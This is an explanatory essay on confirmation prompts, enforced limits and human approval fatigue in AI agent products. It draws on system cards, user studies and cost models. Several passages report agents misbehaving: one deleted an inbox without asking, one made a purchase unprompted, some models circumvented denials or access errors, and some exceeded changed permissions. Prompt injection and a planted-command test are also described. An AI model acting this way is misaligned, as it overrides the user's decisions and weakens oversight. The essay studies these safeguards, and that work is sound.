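# Deliberate friction as a safety measure in AI products

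## What friction means in product design and when it is worth its cost

In product design, friction is any step, delay or effort that a design places between users and what they want. Designers usually try to remove it, but they keep or add some on purpose because a pause before a risky step can prevent harm. AI products now contain a good deal of this deliberate friction. Some assistants ask permission before they act, some chatbots warn users or suggest a break, and some accounts have waiting periods or daily limits. These measures all take time from people who were doing nothing wrong, so the case for each one depends on how much harm it prevents.

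Suppose a user asks an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools, here an email program) to tidy an inbox. The agent sorts several hundred messages without interruption, then comes to a project folder that nobody has opened for two years. Before deleting it, the agent stops and shows the user an approval request, a message that names the folder and warns that its contents will be permanently deleted. The agent then waits for the user to allow or reject the deletion. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers of agents that operate software through the screen, similarly recommends that an agent do as much safe work as it can, ask immediately before it deletes local or cloud data, and explain both the action and the risk.

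An agent told to ask for confirmation does not always do so. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted Yue's inbox without asking. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue had first tried the agent on a small test mailbox, but the full inbox was so large that the agent stopped following the instruction.

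### Friction, sludge and outright blocks

Companies can add friction to benefit themselves rather than their users. The economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "sludge" for the bad kind of friction. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, applied it to design that makes wise decisions harder, and told Quartz, for its article *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, that its two marks are "friction and bad intentions". Thaler's co-author Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge Audits*, defines sludge as any excessive or unjustified friction, whatever the intention, so it includes forms that officials impose without meaning to hurt anyone. One example is a television subscription that takes one click to start but can only be cancelled through a phone call with a long wait and a series of questions.

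There is no settled definition of sludge. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, compares several and notes that Sunstein's later book allows for sludge that makes people better off, while Thaler's examples include a Ponzi scheme, which need not involve friction. A narrow definition is the most useful for commercial AI products because it keeps the company's interest in view. In this sense, sludge is friction that serves the company against the user's interest, such as a hard-to-find cancel button. Even so, an outsider cannot always tell whether a given step is sludge or helpful friction. Sunstein counts an "are you sure?" before cancelling an order among the helpful questions, and it may well be, but the seller also gains whenever a customer abandons the cancellation.

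Friction leaves an action available to anyone who takes the extra step, whereas a block prevents it entirely. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for handling an agent's risky actions, includes this distinction by making the agent choose whether to execute an action, ask about it or refuse it. OpenAI's guide also includes both. It calls for confirmation before deleting data, but a developer who keeps a list of permitted sites and actions should block everything else. In an intermediate case, changing a password, the guide requires the user to take over from the agent for the final step.

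A little friction can stop a large share of people. Sunstein describes an experiment by Tasoff and Letzler in which participants had to mail in a form to collect a payment. They put their chance of doing so within 30 days at about 80%, but only 31% did. When the experimenters dropped the requirement to print and sign one page, the figure rose to about 54%. Reminders had no effect. These people wanted the money and had a right to it, so a designer who adds a step for safety should expect it to stop some legitimate users as well as harmful actions.

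### From removing effort to adding it

The usual argument for removing friction is that difficulty frustrates customers and drives them away. In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) accepted that good design should generally be easy to use but argued that effortless use can become mindless. People answer too fast and make mistakes, or end up dealing with work email on a Saturday night without meaning to.

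Their remedy was the "microboundary", a small obstacle before an interaction that gives a person a moment to reflect. They compared it to a milder form of keeping a credit card in a block of ice, where the owner has to wait for the ice to melt and may think better of the purchase. The idea draws on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thought and slower, deliberate thought. The obstacle is supposed to prompt a switch from the fast kind to the slow kind.

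Cox and colleagues supported the idea with earlier experiments, some of them their own. In one, people who copied numbers from a less legible font made fewer errors without measurably slowing down. In others, lockouts, which briefly prevent a person from continuing, made people more attentive, partly because they couldn't click straight through a dialog box. When the lockout lasted too long, people turned to another task and the pause had no benefit. Cox and colleagues left open whether microboundaries keep working when people see them often, or whether people habituate, responding less to a signal that keeps returning without consequence. Five years later, Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, were still gathering researchers to decide which questions about friction to study first and where friction fits best.

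Chen and Schmidt (2024) applied the idea to AI in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*. They sort positive friction into four types, based on whether it holds action back or stimulates it, and whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens the person to other possibilities.

| Type | Effect on action | Purpose | Example for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
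| Saving me from myself | Holds back | Existing goal | A notice under ChatGPT's input box to check important information |
| Questioning assumptions | Holds back | Other possibilities | Grammarly's highlighting of gendered pronouns |
| Stimulating action | Stimulates | Existing goal | Tesla's Autosteer, which requires hands on the wheel |
| Deprioritizing efficiency | Stimulates | Other possibilities | Rules that academics explain AI's part in their research |

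Chen and Schmidt offer a framework with illustrative cases. They did not test whether any of the four types changes behaviour, and some of their cases are discouraging. They judge the ChatGPT notice too weak to have stopped people from believing the model's invented references. Tesla drivers learned to defeat the steering-wheel check with oranges or with weights, which were still among the best sellers in their Amazon category in 2023.

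### Four ways friction can prevent harm

It helps to sort friction by how it prevents harm, since that determines which failures it can address. The four relevant failures are user error, such as picking the wrong folder; user impulse, when a person wants something now that they will regret later; agent error, when the AI misreads the request or goes beyond it; and misuse, when the person intends the harm.

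Friction can *prompt thought* by getting people to look again and notice what they would otherwise have missed. This makes it well suited to reducing user error. It can also help people catch an agent's error if they know enough to recognise one. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes a trial in which Renée Richardson Gosline and a team at Accenture tested a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. A medium amount of friction led employees to scrutinise the text without slowing them much. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they see or accept an AI's answer, relies on the same effect. Prompting thought doesn't do much against misuse, because someone who means to cause harm has usually thought about it already.

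Friction can also *let an impulse fade* with time, even if the person learns nothing new. It usually takes the form of a cooling-off period, which is either a fixed wait before a decision takes effect or a time afterwards when the person can cancel it. Sunstein points to the cooling-off period that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on door-to-door sales in 1972, and to waiting periods for gun purchases. On its own, a wait helps with little besides users' impulses. A mistaken belief can outlast the wait, and an agent's faulty plan will stay faulty unless someone uses the time to inspect it.

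An approval request can *bring in a second check*. In the mailbox example, the user checks the agent, which is friction's main defence against agent error. A colleague or an automated reviewer can also do this check, and may catch the user's errors and impulses too. Against misuse, the check has to come from someone other than the misuser, since a fraudster would simply approve their own fraudulent message.

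Finally, friction can *make an action take more effort or money*. An identity check or a message limit is a small nuisance to someone who meets it once but a serious expense to someone who needs ten thousand accounts, so this approach suits misuse, especially misuse that depends on volume. The added effort can also put off an impulsive user, as the block of ice does. This approach does little about agent error, since extra steps do not tire software. It also fails where there is an easy way around it, as Tesla found with the steering-wheel weights.

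### When a request pays for itself

The idea of weighing an interruption against its benefit predates today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, and the software chose the option with the highest expected value. Asking is usually better than acting when the user does not want the service, and worse when the user does. This produces two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

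A similar calculation works for an approval request that guards against harm. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the share of the agent's proposed actions that are harmful
- *d*, the catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer blocks
- *H*, the loss averted when the reviewer blocks a harmful action
- *c*, the cost of answering the request
- *w*, the rate at which the reviewer wrongly rejects good actions
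- *B*, the benefit lost with each good action wrongly rejected

A proposed action is harmful with probability *p*, and the reviewer then stops it with probability *d*, so the average saving per request is *p* × *d* × *H*. The reviewer spends *c* every time. With probability 1 − *p* the action was a good one, and a wrong rejection then costs *w* × *B* on average. The request pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *B*

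In an example with invented figures, one action in a thousand is harmful (*p* = 0.001), each harmful action costs $500, and the reviewer never rejects a good one (*w* = 0). Answering a request takes five seconds of the reviewer's time, which is worth $60 an hour, so each request costs about $0.083 (*c*). A careful reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful actions (*d* = 0.9) saves an average of $0.45 per request, more than five times its cost. A reviewer who catches one in ten (*d* = 0.1) saves $0.05, so each request loses about three cents. Requests break even when the reviewer catches about one harmful action in six (*d* ≈ 0.17).

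Sunstein, following US government practice, values an hour of people's time at about $27. At that rate, five seconds cost less than four cents, and even a request to the inattentive reviewer would be narrowly worth its cost. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects one good action in a hundred, and each is worth $20, the cost per request rises from the earlier 8 cents to about 28, and the reviewer has to catch more than half of the harmful actions for the request to be worth it.

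*H* depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action, which is why deletion is a common trigger. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an earlier agent that used a web browser, describes sorting actions by how severe the risk is and how easily a bad outcome can be reversed, and requiring confirmation for steps such as sending emails or deleting calendar events. By the same reasoning, deleting a folder has less need of a confirmation request if the folder can be recovered for a month than if it is erased immediately.

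The test is incomplete because an agent may have reason to ask even when the calculation favours acting. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework in the same tradition, subtracts separate penalties for interrupting a person, asking a question, acting wrongly and intruding on privacy. It also rules out external action when the agent does not know whether it has authorization, however favourable the calculation, but still allows the agent to ask.

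In longer tasks a request can save time, because an early mistake spoils later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the user's total time. In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. However, the model assumes that a person who checks a step judges it correctly, which amounts to setting *d* at 1. In the paper's preliminary study, volunteers whose only job was to check failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as wrong. In the other three, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find where the error began.

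So someone has to measure *d* by putting known harmful actions in front of reviewers and counting how many they block. A designer cannot infer it from the wording of a request or the fact that a person clicked "allow". It can also change for the same reviewer. *SAFETY SENTRY* cites long-standing research in which large numbers of confirmation prompts led people to trust the machine too readily and to tire of its alarms. Adding a request can therefore lower the catch rate on all the others, and *c* does not include that loss.

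## How AI agents are made to stop and ask before acting

Before a user sees an approval request, the company must decide which actions need one, and the agent must recognise that it is about to take such an action. Either step can go wrong, and the agent can also mishandle the user's answer. OpenAI's agents are a useful example because the company has published test results for several generations of them, starting with Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025.

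### From a risky action to a question

OpenAI distinguished between the tasks a user gives its Operator agent and the actions the agent takes to complete them. Buying a pair of shoes is a task, and searching for shoes, going to the checkout page and completing the purchase are actions. OpenAI matched the safeguard to the risk of each action. Operator could search freely, but it had to ask before completing the purchase because that step could leave the user with the wrong shoes. It was supposed to refuse some tasks outright, such as buying or selling stocks.

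The agent then has to recognise risky actions. This is hard for an agent that works through the screen, because sending an email and opening a menu are both clicks. The agent has to read the page to work out what a click will do.

An agent that does the safe steps before asking gives the user a specific action to approve. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to email a request for a password reset. Operator writes the email, leaves the draft open on the screen and asks whether to send it. In another, the user wants to delete every email under a label for GitHub notifications. Operator selects the emails and asks whether to go ahead and delete them.

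The user in the second example had already asked for that deletion, so a question that repeats the instruction gives them little to check. They need to know which emails the agent selected, but Operator's message included neither a list nor a number, and the user could only find out by looking at the mailbox. A request is more useful when it shows the details the agent could have got wrong, such as the recipient, the amount or the date.

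Finally, the agent has to act on the answer. If its request is approved, it can go ahead, and if it is corrected, it should change its plan. If it is refused, it should stop or find a safer way to do the job, but it may instead try to get around the refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this in simulated office work, with each run starting just after an automated reviewer had denied the agent's request. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying much the same command. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, never tried to get around the denial.

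Both models did worse when the obstacle was an ordinary barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and a model might take a user's refusal more seriously than an error message. Still, a refusal protects the user only if the agent accepts it or something else enforces it.

An agent can also treat a user's approval as covering things the user never considered. OpenAI tested for this with its *dots*, always-on agents that it launched in September 2026 and that keep working between conversations. Each trial gave a dot a long series of related tasks, and its permissions often changed between tasks without the user pointing this out. With five tasks between the first and the last, the dot moderately exceeded its permission in 8.6% of trials, for example by carrying information between unrelated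 tasks or editing a shared document. With ten tasks in between, the figure was 19.7%. There were no severe breaches. Dots did better when the change was explicit. In a separate test, they adjusted correctly in all 17 cases where a permission explicitly changed partway through a task.

### A trained habit and an enforced limit

To make an agent stop, a developer can either train or instruct the model to ask, or build software that holds the action back until the user approves it, whatever the model does.

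According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model was trained to follow a confirmation policy, a written set of rules about when to ask the user before acting. OpenAI puts these rules in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's own, so it can change them as soon as it finds a problem, without retraining the model. Outside developers can also write their own version. The model can use judgement about actions the rules don't list, but if it misjudges an action, the policy itself doesn't block it.

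In February 2025, soon after OpenAI released its Operator agent, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. He wanted it only to search, but Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him first. OpenAI's own policy required confirmation before any purchase.

Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was an even weaker safeguard, because it was only a sentence in their conversation. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens long conversations by summarising the older parts, which is called compaction. Yue reported that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and that the instruction was lost during it. The agent could still delete email, but it no longer had the instruction meant to restrain it.

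A system message is safer than a sentence in the conversation because the software can supply it again after each summary, but the model may still fail to follow it. An enforced limit would have prevented unapproved deletions even if the agent had lost the rule. For example, the mail software could have let the agent read and sort messages but held every deletion until Yue approved it in a separate window.

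Enforced limits work only if the software recognises the action. This is easy when the agent sends a mail program a command to delete a message, but much harder when it clicks on a web page, because the software may receive only the position of the click. The agent may also be able to get the same result another way, such as by deleting the message through the website if the mail program blocks it. For these reasons, a developer will usually want enforced limits on the few most dangerous actions and a trained habit of asking for the rest.

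Watch mode, which OpenAI introduced with Operator, required users to monitor the agent on certain websites, such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused automatically. It displayed a notice that the site handled sensitive data, and the user could keep the task paused or return to monitor it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar rule for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor. Once that agent entered a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task.

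Watch mode does not depend on the agent recognising a risky action, so it can help when the agent fails to ask. But it can only establish that someone is there. A user who has the page open but is talking on the phone may satisfy it, and even an attentive user has to notice the mistake and step in before the agent finishes. Watch mode also removes much of the benefit of delegating the task. Dots are meant to work while their users do other things, and they could not do that if a rule stopped them whenever the user left.

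### How current consumer agents ask for approval

Users of OpenAI's dots decide which apps to connect and what the dot may do on its own, and they can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two more controls. Users can set their own preferences about what the dot may do in a setting called Custom Rules, and a second model reviews certain actions before the dot takes them and can block them without involving the user.

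Dots also have their own confirmation policy, which the software gives more weight than the equivalent policy in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After people hired to attack the system found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation, OpenAI revised the policy and retested some of the scenarios. The changes helped even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

One reason for these layers is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or on a web page. An agent that follows them may try to forward private files or redirect a payment, and an approval request gives the user a chance to notice. OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails over 100 runs. About a third were attacks, and none succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, dots commonly held back from the risky action and notified or asked the user.

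Payments have a stricter control. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, initially for the dots of US Pro subscribers. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises "a security check for every purchase". The user first reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details, and Wallet keeps a record of what the user approved.

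This limit is enforced because the agent has no token to pay with until the user approves. Requiring a fingerprint also helps, because an agent that controls a browser might be able to click an "approve" button but cannot supply its user's finger. If Operator had been using something like Wallet, it could have filled a basket with $31 eggs but not paid for them without approval. The protection covers only purchases made through Wallet, so an agent logged in to a shop that has the user's card on file might still be able to order without a token. OpenAI also expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits they set.

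An agent can leak private information by opening a link, though this seems much less risky than making a payment. An attacker might trick the agent into opening a web address with the user's private details written into it, and the attacker's server would record them. In January 2026 OpenAI described a defence that compares each address with an index of public pages, compiled without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain anything from this user's conversation, and the agent can open it. If it isn't, the agent either looks for another source or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. Most links need no warning, so the agent interrupts the user only when there is some reason to.

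Google and Anthropic use similar controls for their browser agents. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, users could allow or revoke access to individual websites, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. In December 2025, Google said its Chrome agent would ask before completing a purchase, sending a message or visiting a sensitive site such as a bank. The agent would also need permission to sign in with a saved password, and the model would never see the password, so it could not disclose it.

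### How often agents ask when they should

Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling the jobs that it expected users to assign, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Someone could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- It sent an email to the wrong person.
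- It wrongly removed labels from batches of emails, on two occasions.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

OpenAI then trained Operator to ask and measured its *confirmation recall*, the share of actions requiring approval that the agent asked about first. Recall averaged 92% on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI later reported 91.0% for ChatGPT agent but said the true rate was higher because the test had wrongly counted many successes as failures. That agent did better on what OpenAI calls critical actions, such as payments and high-stakes messages. The table below shows some of the scores OpenAI has since published for a series of models.

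| Agent or model | General actions | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | not given | not given |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 93% | 100% | 99% |

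The tests may have changed between releases, so small differences mean little. Still, the general figure moved surprisingly little in eighteen months, given how much the models improved in other ways. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the tests, as it did for ChatGPT agent, and some from real disagreement about which everyday actions an agent should ask about first. A payment is easy to recognise, but people could reasonably disagree about whether an agent should ask before it changes a shared calendar.

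An agent that scores 93% and takes two actions a day that need approval would act without approval about once a week. Most of those actions would do no harm, because the agent would have done the right thing anyway. For payments, a score of 98% means one in fifty goes through without the agent asking, which may be too many for purchases the user cannot return. That is a good reason to have an enforced limit like Wallet's on top of the model's training.

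Recall also does not measure what share of an agent's requests were unnecessary. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be very tedious to use. Judging whether a model asks well requires both figures, and OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 do not include that share alongside recall. An improvement in recall could therefore simply mean that the agent interrupts more often.

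### Do confirmations cut risk by 90%?

In Operator's system card, OpenAI stated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by "approximately 90%", but gave no calculation. The figure is close to the 92% recall, which suggests that OpenAI may have counted each confirmation request as a prevented mistake.

Asking the user prevents a mistake only if the user notices it and says no. If the agent asks about a share *r* of its harmful actions and users catch a share *d* of those, confirmations remove *r* × *d* of the harm. With *r* at 0.92, users would have to catch about 98 of every 100 harmful actions they are asked about to reduce harm by 90%. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%. At the catch rate of Zhou and colleagues' volunteers, confirmations would remove about 80% of the harm, and a busy person answering the tenth request of the day could well do worse.

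The 92% figure may also be too high for *r*. OpenAI measured recall across all actions that needed approval, but only the harmful ones matter here, and the agent may be less likely to ask about those. In the egg purchase, for example, Operator may have misread a request to find eggs as a request to buy them. That misreading could have both caused the purchase and made asking for approval seem unnecessary.

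The original sample was also small, with only five serious errors in 100 prompts. If OpenAI repeated those prompts with confirmations switched on, the reduction would be 80% if one of the five errors remained and 100% if none did. The true effect on serious errors could be anywhere in that range or well below it.

Better evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces, with and without the confirmation policy. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It counted how often the agent caused an unintended outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment.

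| Model | All unintended outcomes, without policy | With policy | Unauthorised payments, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy removed roughly 60% of unintended outcomes, a large effect for a page of instructions. It worked best against unauthorised payments, which fell by more than 80%. Sol's rate of data exfiltration, meaning the release of private information, fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. One likely reason is that an agent can tell when it is about to pay for something, but may not realise that an ordinary message or form contains private information.

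For GPT-6 Astra the policy made little difference overall, because the model was already much more careful without it. OpenAI trained Astra both to take care with consequential actions and to follow the policy, so it may have learned some of the caution the policy calls for. The policy still cut its unauthorised payments by more than a third, but its data exfiltration rate was about the same without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). As models improve, written rules about asking may therefore prevent fewer accidents than they did in 2025, while the requests still take up the user's time.

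This experiment measures what agents do, so it is a fairer test than recall alone. It cannot provide the missing value of *d*, which depends on how carefully people read the requests.

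## How carefully people answer approval requests

Researchers have only recently begun to measure catch rates for AI agents, but they have studied a similar problem in computer security since the 2000s. Browsers warn users before opening a site that looks dangerous, and the user decides whether to turn back. Like an approval request, the warning delays something the user wants and helps only if the user pays attention.

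### What browser warnings showed

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) reviewed a series of discouraging laboratory studies. In one from 2006, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a warning without reading it, and only one could later recall its contents. Akhawe and Felt then studied how people behave on their own computers by counting responses to more than 25 million warnings among Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data.

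Most people heeded most kinds of warning. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of warnings about malicious software and 9.1% of warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The figures for Chrome users were 23.2% and 18.0%. The exception was Chrome's warning that it could not verify a site's identity, which users clicked through 70.2% of the time, compared with 33.0% for Firefox's equivalent.

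Part of that gap reflects how often the warnings appeared rather than how persuasive they were. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. A later field experiment provides better evidence that design matters. When a redesigned Chrome warning used visual cues to promote the safe choice, the share of people who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

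Extra clicks did not seem to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users bypassed these warnings more often. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary. They had not set out to test this, and the two browsers differed in other ways. Still, developers should not expect much from adding a second confirmation to an approval request.

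People rarely open details hidden behind a link. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" explanation on 1.6% of identity warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". If a reviewer needs to know which folder an agent will delete, the folder's name has to be in the request itself.

Akhawe and Felt also saw signs of fatigue. The most common identity error in Chrome accounted for 56% of those warnings. Users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired security certificates, a much rarer error, the rate was 57.4%, and about half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. The errors also differ in meaning, so this comparison can't show that repetition caused the difference in behavior. Testing that required following the same people as they saw the same warnings repeatedly.

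### What repetition does to attention

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply by the second viewing and kept falling. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the same group tested whether attention to warnings recovers with rest. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four different forms, with changes such as a red background or a jiggling motion. Attention fell within each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week.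 Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

People in the scanner only rated how serious the warnings were, so Vance and colleagues then ran a field experiment to record real decisions. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. About a third of the lists included something alarming, such as permission to delete the user's photos or charge purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions were unacceptable and were instructed not to install any app that requested one.

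At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, while those who saw changing designs refused 76%.

These students knew exactly what to look for and saw fewer than five permission lists a day. A coding agent can produce that many requests in a few minutes. The students also had more reason to keep looking, since one list in three was risky. Someone supervising an agent may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a harmful one, so their attention could well fall faster. Changing the look of a request seems worth trying, but three weeks is too short to tell whether people get used to the changes too.

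### A planted command in 1,053 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval requests from an AI agent. Anthropic wanted to know whether it could safely replace most requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automated action check, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Approving the request did no damage because only its text had changed.

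Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The check also blocked the other 137 commands that testers blocked. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding a person to the check would have raised its catch rate by about half a percentage point.

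A second reviewer is most valuable for catching harmful actions that the first one misses, but the testers rarely did so. They caught about 15% of the commands that the software check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it let through. Six is a small number, but the result doesn't suggest that people were compensating for what the software missed.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as they accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic did not report whether the command's timing was random. If it was not, some of the fall may have come from hasty testers, who would have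 reached their fiftieth request sooner.

Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. Years of clicking through dialog boxes may have already habituated them. They may also have cared more about finishing the job than about protecting a machine that wasn't theirs.

That second possibility seriously limits the study. Nobody's own files were at risk, and people take laboratory dangers less seriously. In an earlier study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. A developer might read more carefully if the command could wipe their own laptop. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

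Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It reported results only for dangerous commands, so the experiment does not show how often the check would have blocked harmless ones. The catch rate for developers working on their own projects could be well above 13.6%. But the gap between the testers and the check was so large that only very serious problems with the experiment could reverse it.

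### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for individual actions, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same rate when harmful actions are rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who blocks every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading it would approve 100%.

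The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to say no and seem to read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users usually see it before they have turned to something else. However, people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step.

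Developers' own accounts are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

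In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they are right, a catch rate measured on one kind of request may not apply to another. But people probably overstate how careful they are, and someone who reads a command carefully may still fail to recognise that it is harmful.

Developers who review code carefully do not always review approval requests carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative, and people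 who use agents heavily may hear about more incidents. Still, telling people about the dangers is unlikely to be enough to make them review requests carefully.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from a user's past answers should not take repeated approvals of an action as proof that the user wants it approved in future. Someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may have been tired or in a hurry.

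### What a low catch rate does to the benefit

In the earlier cost example, one action in a thousand was harmful, each harmful action cost $500 and each request took about eight cents' worth of time. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, each request saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × $500, or 6.8 cents, for a net loss of about a cent and a half. At 17%, the early-session rate, requests roughly break even. At a catch rate of 5%, each request saves 2.5 cents, less than a third of what it costs.

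Whether approval requests are worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a harmful action cost more than about $610, requests would be worthwhile even at a 13.6% catch rate, and losing a company's production database costs far more than that. Careless reviewers also tend to be quick. Someone who answers in one second uses less than two cents' worth of time, so even their poor catch rate would justify the request, provided the interruption does not break their concentration. A low catch rate is therefore a stronger reason to stop asking about minor actions than about serious ones.

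Reviewers can only catch what the agent asks them about. OpenAI's Operator had a confirmation recall of 92%. If its users had caught harmful actions at the rate of Anthropic's testers, the share stopped would have been

0.92 × 0.136 ≈ 0.125

or about one in eight. OpenAI put the reduction in risk at approximately 90%.

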